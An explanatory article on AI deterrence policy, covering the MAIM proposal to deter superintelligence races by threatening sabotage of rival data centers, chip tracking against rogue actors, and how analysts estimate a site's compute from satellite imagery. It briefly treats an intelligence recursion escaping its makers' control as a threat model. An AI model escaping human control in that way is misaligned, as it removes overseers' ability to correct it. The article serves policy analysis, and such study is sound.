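# Data-Center Visibility and Chip Tracking in AI Deterrence Strategies

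## Why do AI chips and data centers matter to deterrence?

Some strategists hope that data-center visibility and chip tracking can keep the international competition over artificial intelligence (AI) from ending in catastrophe. Under data-center visibility, the great powers, chiefly the United States and China, would each keep their largest AI installations where the other could see them and, if necessary, sabotage them, so that neither would dare to race alone for a commanding lead. Chip tracking is aimed at terrorist groups and small hostile states, which cannot build advanced AI without specialized hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal of this kind, includes both measures and calls its deterrent part mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a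 former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data-labeling company Scale AI.

Data-center visibility and chip tracking both depend on the fact that present-day AI requires a great deal of machinery. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and carry them across a border unseen, but computing power comes from hardware that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity.

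### Chips, training and very large sites

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous body of text, images and other material. The result is stored as a file of weights. Running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference.

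An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run large models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images on a screen. Compute is the amount of calculation a project uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion a second, so it would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has been growing about fivefold a year.

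Running a model takes much less compute than training it, but a company serving millions of users, or a government that wants thousands of copies working at once, still needs a great many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has for running them.

AI chips sit in data centers. Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings, generally less than 10 km apart, as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and house hardware specialized for AI. Inside, the chips are stacked in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building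 release the heat. Because the racks draw so much power, developers choose sites for their electricity supply. Distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross an ocean.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, as updated on 6 November 2026, listed the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest operating site. Its computing hardware alone had an estimated capacity of 1,037 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

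Developers put so many chips in one place because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data. In the simplest scheme, each group of chips processes a share of a batch of data and works out how it would adjust the model's weights, and then all the groups must combine their adjustments before they move on. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical run of 10 gigawatts (10,000 megawatts) spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, and to avoid wasting time the sites would have to exchange their results in a quarter of a second. That would require links with about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic data cable. On a single campus, the distances are short, fewer connections can fail, and the developer deals with one set of permits. Companies have mostly built this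 way. OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5, its leading model in the spring of 2026, at its site in Abilene, Texas.

Engineers prefer to train a model at one site, but they could spread the work across several. In the same calculation, the long-distance network costs about $410 million, under one percent of the cost of building the data centers, and lengthens a hundred-day run by five days at most. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports Microsoft's announcement that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to operate as one system. Epoch AI still expects developers to choose single large campuses where they can get the power. A deterrence strategy that relies on a handful of conspicuous targets depends on developers continuing to make that choice.

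### What deterrence requires

Deterring a government means persuading it in advance that an act will fail or do it more harm than good. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this with American efforts to keep China from invading Taiwan. Washington keeps its policy deliberately ambiguous, but the implied red line, the act that would trigger a response, is the start of a large-scale attack. The threat will do little to deter Beijing unless it believes that the United States has both the capability to respond, with ships, aircraft and missiles within reach, and the will to accept the losses it would suffer by responding.

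Deterrence by denial lowers an attacker's chance of success, for example by arming Taiwan so that an invasion would probably fail. Threatening economic sanctions that would leave China worse off even after a successful invasion is deterrence by punishment, which raises the expected cost of attacking. Roughly, a government weighs the value of the prize, multiplied by its chance of getting it, against the expected cost of trying, so a larger prize takes more denial or punishment to deter. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr, MIRI adds that analysts often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to set off a wider conflict.

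Few governments would launch missile strikes without trying milder measures first. An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. In this case, the steps might be a formal protest, sanctions, the interception of ships, and then attacks on the invasion fleet. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the deterring state find out whether the milder measures are enough.

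Strategists also consider crisis stability, which is high when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Suppose most American aircraft in the region were parked on a few exposed runways. China would gain by bombing them, and American commanders, knowing this, would feel pressure to use the aircraft before losing them. Dispersing the aircraft would reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first, without adding any firepower.

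Hardware is central to proposals to deter an AI race because a data-center campus that uses as much power as a city is easier to watch and damage than an algorithm. A foreign government can hardly tell whether a research team has had a good idea, and it has little to strike if it finds out. Whether data centers are visible or fragile enough for threats against them to work is disputed.

MAIM takes its model and its name from nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither would gain by launching one. MAD depends on a secure second strike, meaning weapons that would survive the first attack because they are on submarines hidden at sea or on mobile launchers. If one side could find those weapons, or shoot down the few missiles left after its own attack, the other could no longer retaliate,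 and in a crisis both would have reason to fire early.

### The premise about superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Strategists who want to deter a race for it assume that a state with sole possession of it could overturn the balance of power.

The argument begins with how fast AI could advance if AI systems did all the research and built their own successors, which Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would nominally equal the labor of a million researchers working without breaks. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a rival that started a few months behind might end up years behind.

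Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with such a lead could apply it to every branch of military technology at once. They distinguish a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact, from what they call a strategic monopoly, which would give one state control over its rivals' fate. Most of their examples of a strategic monopoly are attacks on the secure second strike: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, AI systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defense that stops any remaining missiles. They fear that superintelligence could eliminate the secure second strike, on which MAD depends.

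These are only possibilities, and a skeptic can dispute several steps in the argument. AI research may meet diminishing returns no matter how many artificial researchers work on it. A navy with a design for a better submarine detector would still have to build and deploy the detectors, while its rival could add decoys or more missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for some of this. They think a recursion that falls well short of an explosion could still give its owner a lead that lasts for years. They also think some of the decisive weapons may be ones nobody has yet imagined, a claim that is hard to test.

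Deterrence, though, depends as much on what leaders believe as on what is true. In the early 1960s, before China had tested a nuclear weapon, American officials seriously considered crippling its nuclear program because they feared what a nuclear China would do. A government that thinks a rival is close to a strategic monopoly might likewise consider crippling the rival's data center. Even if it expected the rival to fail, it would have reason to fear that the AI would escape its makers' control and endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this loss of control as the likely result of a full-speed recursion with present safeguards.

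### Why strategists compare chips with uranium

Threats of sabotage are suited to deterring an opponent that has large data centers to lose. They do little to deter what Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which might use a much smaller system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The strategy for these actors is modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

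Nuclear nonproliferation works largely by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb needs a certain quantity of it, and producing that much takes conspicuous industrial plants. Knowledge is much harder to contain, but Sastry and colleagues, reviewing the historical research, find that access to information about weapon design has often been insufficient to produce a weapon. So governments concentrate on the scarce material, which inspectors can count and guards can protect. The record is imperfect, since North Korea built its arsenal partly with the help of illegal supply networks. Yet Sastry and colleagues note that no act of nuclear terrorism has occurred in nearly 80 years, and they give the system some of the credit.

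They see similar properties in AI chips. Large collections of chips are detectable because they need a lot of space and power. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, or a cloud company can refuse to rent one out, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they can do. A small number of firms dominate the design of advanced chips, their fabrication, and the manufacture of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A government that wanted to know where the chips go could start with those firms. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "compute security" to mean knowing reliably where high-end chips are and keeping them from rogue actors.

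Sastry and colleagues describe two of the limits to comparing chips with nuclear material. First, chips are not radioactive, so a detector at a port cannot pick them out of a cargo, and inspectors cannot rely on the emissions that help them account for uranium and plutonium. Second, someone who steals the plans of a bomb still has to find the uranium, but someone who obtains a trained model's weights has bypassed training, the most expensive stage, and needs only moderate expertise and far fewer chips to run the model than training it took.

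## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to work?

In MAIM, the part of their strategy that concerns great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that powerful states will sabotage any rival that comes close to sole possession of superintelligence, whether or not anyone recommends it. They advise organizing that threat so that it discourages a race without starting a war.

### The argument step by step

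Suppose Chinese intelligence officers learn that an American company is about to begin an intelligence recursion. China is in danger whether the company controls the resulting AI or loses control of it, so officials in Beijing who disagree about which is more likely can still agree on stopping the project. American promises would change little. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that a US promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

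Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of those critics, doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could widen the gap. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for one, and that a government cannot base its security on the hope that all of them are wrong. This is a good reason for a cautious government to prepare, but it is not evidence that a recursion would be fast enough to put one country that far ahead.

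The argument also assumes that a threatened government would disable the project instead of waiting to see what came of it. Wildeford and Delaney, along with David Abecassis of MIRI, question whether governments have that much foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little encouragement, because spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is their job even when the stakes are low. That explains why they would prepare an attack, but a head of government would have to believe in the danger strongly enough to risk the consequences of attacking a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable companies.

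Hendrycks has conceded that few leaders held such beliefs when the proposal appeared. In the March 2025 podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said he was describing where the world might be later and did not think the idea was on China's radar yet. He expected decision-makers to adopt such beliefs as AI systems improved.

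A government that wanted to act would have conspicuous data centers to target, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax. Hendrycks told Frazier that nobody could now repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, because satellites would spot an enormous data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing.

Finally, leaders who expect sabotage hold back. A government planning to seize a monopoly has to assume that a rival will cripple the project before it finishes, which makes the project a poor use of several hundred billion dollars. The rival faces the same calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and they think it could arise without a treaty if each side understands its position. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contrasts mutual deterrence, under which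 both sides slow down, with an ordinary arms race, in which each side tries to speed up while slowing the other down.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default condition, meaning that states are already drifting into it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI, says only that a "threat of sabotage" regime of this kind "may be" the default. The regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had enough ability to sabotage them. If either condition is missing, a government could reasonably gamble on finishing first.

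### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the hostile steps into five groups, from mildest to most severe. The first is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers make a project fail or fall short without revealing that anyone attacked it. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts a data center or the services it depends on visibly enough for the victim to know what has happened. The fourth is a kinetic attack, which uses physical force, such as a missile. The fifth is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things its rival values that have nothing to do with AI, or turns to the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack."

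Most steps on the escalation ladder rely on deterrence by denial, which analysts often consider more stable than deterrence by punishment. Sabotage, cyberattacks and missile strikes would all deny the rival the AI system it is trying to build, and only broader hostilities would punish it further.

The authors say they are not calling for attacks on data centers, and they think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that a government alarmed by a rival's project has something to try before missiles. *Against racing to AGI* points out a weakness in this plan. AI may itself improve surveillance and computer security, and if the largest projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the whole deterrent would rest on the threat of missile strikes. A government would then have to choose between doing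 nothing and bombing a nuclear power. The paper calls this situation dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, when talks have failed, a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But a covert attack doesn't work as a warning if the victim mistakes it for an engineering fault, which is easy to do because training runs are unpredictable. A state that wants to be understood may have to act more openly, and so more provocatively, than the sabotage alone requires.

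### Keeping the standoff stable

During the Cold War, governments found that they had to work to maintain mutual vulnerability. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the missile defenses that could have undermined that vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain MAIM in a similar way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* first calls for a clear escalation ladder. Each side should know what steps the other might take, in what order, and that the other is ready to take them. Otherwise, a government that discovers hackers in a data center's cooling system might think a general war was starting. If both sides already understand that such an attack is a response to a particular AI project, the victim has a way to end the crisis by stopping the project or opening it to inspection.

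Large data centers should also be built far from cities. Nuclear planners followed a similar principle, city avoidance, when they aimed weapons at military bases instead of populations. Hendrycks told Frazier that an attacker could disable the power plant next to a data center instead of bombing the data center itself. He said this would be much more provocative if the plant also supplied a city. His example implies that distance alone is not enough, because an attack on a remote data center's power supply could still black out a distant city on the same grid.

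*Superintelligence Strategy* also makes a harder request, asking states to leave their data centers unfortified. It argues that burying a large site would take years longer than building it above ground, and that even a rumor of such work could persuade a rival to attack while it still could. It therefore proposes formal understandings against fortification. Critics dispute both how hard a data center is to protect and whether any government would knowingly leave one exposed.

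The same reasoning applies to secrets. Hendrycks told Frazier that securing AI companies against a superpower's spies would take many years and hurt American competitiveness. He said that more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading companies are Chinese nationals, and that a company requiring security clearances would lose much of its workforce. He also thinks such secrecy would make the standoff less stable, because governments would have to guess more about the purpose of their rivals' projects.

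The same kinds of chips train new models and run customers' chatbots, and a government that could not tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish between the two, and their clearest example of a project that would justify a response is an intelligence recursion. Companies could then keep selling AI services and using AI in medicine or industry without making their data centers targets.

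Inspections would help states establish what a rival's data centers are doing. The threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them, because a government that wants its data centers left alone has a reason to show what they are used for. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, and suggests that AI systems might one day carry out inspections without revealing a company's secrets. Rivals have agreed to remain exposed to one another before, but some later withdrew. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021.

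The last measure is to stop the smuggling of AI chips to rogue actors, because an escalation ladder that Washington and Beijing both understood would not restrain an extremist group.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told Frazier that he used the name MAIM largely to allude to MAD and that the two differ in many ways. The great powers would be subject to both MAIM and nuclear deterrence, which is one reason to worry about a physical strike by one of them on another's data center.

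| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence, or a recursion that might escape control |
| Threatened response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What must stay exposed | Each side's population and economy | Each side's largest AI projects |
| What the deterring state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Knowledge of the project and a way to disable it |
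| Must the target know who attacked? | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Cost of carrying out the threat | Mass death, probably on both sides | Loss of the project, if the conflict goes no further |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can build a more verifiable arrangement |

The main difference is that MAIM threatens prevention, while MAD threatens retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this to answer another objection from Wildeford and Delaney, who argue that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and that the victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the objection holds MAIM to the wrong standard. A state disables a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack to answer. And a government that expects someone to wreck its data center has reason to hold back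 even if it could never prove who did it. (The 2025 paper muddies this slightly, since its conclusion describes the response that a would-be monopolist should expect as "retaliatory".)

The reply succeeds as far as it goes, but prevention has a problem that retaliation mostly avoids. Under MAD, a government can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory before deciding how to respond. Under MAIM, it has to act on a forecast that a project will produce something intolerable if left alone. The forecast may be wrong, and the government will be under pressure to decide early. Because disabling a data center is not suicidal in the way a nuclear exchange would be, the threat is easier to believe, but a leader is also more likely to carry it out on weak evidence.

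Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That action shows that a powerful state will sometimes use force to keep a rival from acquiring a technology. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and Russia could. An American president would have to weigh that risk before attacking an AI project in either country, as their leaders would before attacking one in the United States.

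### Intent and capability

An opponent is dangerous only if it has both the will and the means to do harm, and MAIM targets the will. Neither the United States nor China can realistically deprive the other of all the chips, engineers and electricity that a superintelligence project would need, but each may be able to persuade the other that such a project would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this half of the strategy as constraining the intent of great powers.

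Threats of sabotage would hardly deter rogue actors, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes nonproliferation measures to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of their hands. These measures include securing compute, protecting model weights from theft, and adding safeguards that make AI systems refuse malicious requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen.

Which half applies depends partly on what an AI system can do. Hendrycks suggested to Frazier that AI with expert-level skill in virology would be very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower, which already has more powerful weapons. Great powers have cooperated against biological weapons for this reason, and he expects them to want to keep such AI from spreading too. By contrast, an AI system that could locate nuclear submarines would threaten a great power directly and might give it cause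 for sabotage.

Nonproliferation and deterrence support each other in places. Smuggled chips would weaken deterrence by letting people who cannot be deterred run dangerous projects, so even rivals can both gain from preventing smuggling. The United States and China are each safer if the other knows where its own chips are. But the two goals conflict over secrecy. Nonproliferation requires companies to guard their model weights, while MAIM depends on rival intelligence services being able to observe AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security that defeats terrorists and accepts that it will not defeat a superpower. Any weakness left open to a foreign intelligence service is also open to a criminal group skilled enough to find it, so the arrangement works only while states remain much better at hacking than everyone else.

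### The strategies the authors reject

Some people in the AI industry want no restrictions. They oppose mandatory testing and export controls on chips, and they want American companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models for anyone to download. They argue that restrictions would slow the United States down and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a credible approach to national security because it would put chips and dangerous capabilities in the hands of hostile states and terrorists.

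"Superintelligence Strategy" also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which developers would stop either immediately or when tests revealed a hazardous ability such as advanced hacking. Armed forces want many of those abilities, so discovering one might encourage further development instead of stopping it. Without a way to verify compliance, each government would also suspect the other of continuing in secret and would therefore continue its own work.

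These objections are weaker against a halt enforced by military action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed one in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article in TIME magazine. He called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, track every GPU sold, and set a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war.

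Yudkowsky's article and MAIM both allow for attacks on data centers, but their aims are very different. Yudkowsky wanted to stop everyone, including his own country, from building more powerful AI, and he asked governments not to frame the matter as a contest between nations. MAIM assumes such a contest, in which each state would protect itself against a rival's monopoly. Ordinary AI development would continue, and physical strikes would come late on the escalation ladder. In its simplest form, MAIM also would not need an international agreement, whereas Yudkowsky proposed using force to uphold one.

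*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published by Persuasion in June 2026, proposes a binding international ban, arguing that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They present MAIM's threats and inspections as a way to gain that ability. On this view, deterrence could lead to a treaty, but governments would first have to get through a period of relying mainly on threats to restrain each other.

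*Superintelligence Strategy* also criticizes a third approach, a state project to win the race outright. In late 2024, a commission of the United States Congress recommended a Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people across most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would be easy to see and attack, and that the plan relies on China waiting quietly while the United States either acquired the power to dictate terms or lost control of the AI. They expect China to act against the project before either could happen.

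The Manhattan Project has remained a popular comparison in Washington. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 described the task as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece opposed to the race. The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research and is not a secret project to build superintelligence, but a foreign government might still judge the threat more by the comparison than by what the project does.

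### How the standoff would end

MAIM is a way to gain time. While it lasted, the great powers would keep competing in areas that do not threaten one another's survival. Hendrycks mentioned robotics, chip manufacturing and drones to Frazier as examples. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI will meanwhile make countries richer, giving them more to lose from a conflict, and that tensions between them will ease.

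In those conditions, Hendrycks and colleagues would allow an intelligence recursion, which MAIM exists to deter. It would proceed slowly under the supervision of several countries, with little tolerance for risk and a prior agreement on how to share the benefits. It could eventually produce a superintelligence that no single state controlled. They give no date for this and no test for when relations would be good enough to begin. The improvement in relations is the least certain part of the plan, because it would have to happen while each government kept the means to sabotage the other's most valuable industry.

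## What can a state see of a rival's data centers?

A government that intends to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence has to detect the bid early enough to stop it. Its analysts need to know that a data center exists, how much compute it holds, and what its chips are computing. They can usually be confident that a very large site exists. They can also estimate its compute, though the accuracy of these estimates varies widely. From outside, they can learn very little about the workload, which determines whether the site is dangerous.

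Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers use commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. A major power also has its own satellites, intercepted communications and spies, so it can presumably learn at least as much.

### Finding the site

The search usually begins with a written lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county and found a large patch of newly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

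From above, a modern AI data center looks like a warehouse with fan-topped cooling units, rows of backup generators along its walls, and a substation where high-voltage power arrives. In China the substation is often in its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of this size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

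Satellites are most useful during construction. The Federation's study followed a data center that Khazna, a developer, was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. A foreign government that relied on the announcements would have been wrong about the opening by more than a year, whereas watching the site would have given it plenty of warning. At Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, about 16 months passed between the first land clearing and the opening of the first seven buildings.

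The Federation of American Scientists says images are much less useful for finding data centers that nobody has mentioned. As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

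Epoch AI's database covers China less thoroughly than the United States, where most of the listed sites are. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which models how countries compete for national power through AI, used eleven sites from the database that had complete figures, one of which was Chinese. Epoch AI has since added others, and it now accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. National totals are still uncertain. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute from outside in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but could only hope that the American government secretly keeps a credible figure.

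### Estimating the compute

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a data center's cooling equipment indicates how much power its chips can use. Epoch AI's researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and width of a unit's fans predict how much heat it can remove. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated the building's cooling capacity from these figures at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

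Two divisions then lead from the cooling to the chips:

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, and the power needed per chip includes a share of the power used by the surrounding server and network equipment. If the company has not said which chips it uses, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

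Based on product specifications, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The model has been more accurate in practice, with predictions between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where Epoch AI had one. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same comparison data. They also estimate that 80% of their figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimate 500 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 360 and 700 megawatts.

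Misidentifying equipment can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Analysts can check the cooling estimate against the power supply. In the United States, a company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Developers often install enough generators to run the whole site, although this is less and less true of the largest sites. Analysts can also look at substations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of one planned substation, 150 megawatts. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would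 supply a similar amount. The utility's announcement of a further 150 megawatts fits this estimate. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six separate sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Much of this evidence exists because the United States is an open country. Memphis residents learned that xAI was running more gas turbines than its permit allowed after opponents of the project commissioned a flight that photographed 35 turbines at the site. Chinese intelligence officers could follow the dispute in the newspapers, while American officers cannot charter a similar flight over Inner Mongolia.

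A state can learn a good deal about a rival's data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate is based on a count of cooling towers, company disclosures, a local government notice that one building had passed its completion checks, and a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. The Chinese authorities could stop publishing such details if they thought foreigners were using them to choose targets.

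### A worked example: Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the name Amazon gives to the computing cluster it built for Anthropic, and the New Carlisle campus is part of it. In a table based on Epoch AI's data, Clancy and Naugle list the campus at 751 megawatts and 471,566 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips could in theory do as many 8-bit calculations per second as that many H100s. The actual chips are Amazon's own Trainium2. Dividing one figure by the other gives the power behind each unit of compute:

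751,000 kilowatts ÷ 471,566 ≈ 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent

The 751 megawatts appear to include cooling. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 626 megawatts of IT power for the same amount of compute. Multiplying that by 1.2, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses at an Amazon site, gives 751. Without the allowance, the figure is about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It was still about 1.3 in October 2026, when the campus had grown to 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts.

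Analysts can't simply apply this ratio to another site. In the same table, it ranges from about 1.0 kilowatt per H100-equivalent at xAI's Colossus 2 to 3.1 at a Google site in Oklahoma, largely because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An analyst who knew that a site used 751 megawatts, but not which chips it held, could defend any estimate from about 240,000 to 750,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese campus that looked as large as an American one might be much less capable. On Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for each unit of compute.

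New Carlisle is also hard to measure because Amazon cools its buildings there directly with air, which leaves no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI relied instead on permits, an estimate that buildings begin operating about five months after their roofs are finished, and an interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. A government trying to hide the site's capacity could have withheld most of this evidence.

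### What the chips are computing

Even if the figure of 1.6 kilowatts were exact, a state could not tell from it whether Anthropic was using the chips at New Carlisle to train a new model, to answer customers' questions, or to run AI systems that designed their own successors. The figure is also for full capacity, whereas the average data center in the database uses 60% to 80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI.

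Sometimes it is unclear even who is using a data center, since companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic as the user of the Mississippi campus but marks this as speculative. Renting also means that a country's data centers don't show how much compute its developers can use. An American satellite watching Inner Mongolia would miss a Chinese project running on rented chips in Malaysia or Texas. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that researchers know roughly how many chips China makes and buys, but that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute it rents from them.

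Analysts can often tell from images whether a building is operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for cars parked outside, water vapor above the towers, and streaks of color over the cooling fans, which appear in an image when the blades are turning. It could also distinguish two zones whose cooling is dense enough for AI from a third that looks like an ordinary data center. Analysts can learn little more from images, because a finished site's outward appearance changes little from month to month, whatever its owner does with it.

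Electricity use over time might reveal more. Clancy and Naugle describe training as long, intensive work that uses a fairly predictable amount of power, while the power used for inference rises and falls with demand. They assume that training keeps the hardware busy 80% of the time and inference 40%. A foreign intelligence service that had broken into a grid operator's computers might therefore recognize a months-long training run. But Clancy and Naugle note that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, are making inference almost as demanding as training.

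An intelligence recursion would be even harder to recognize. AI systems doing research would run as inference and train many experimental models to test their ideas. A company with human researchers and many customers produces much the same mixture of inference and training. The difference is whether humans or AI systems decide on the next experiment, which satellites and power meters can't detect. A government would need a source inside the company, access to its computers, or an agreed on-site check to confirm any activity it decides should trigger a response. Hendrycks is right that satellites would spot an enormous data center in the desert, but they would show only that the site exists.

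### Arnold's four problems

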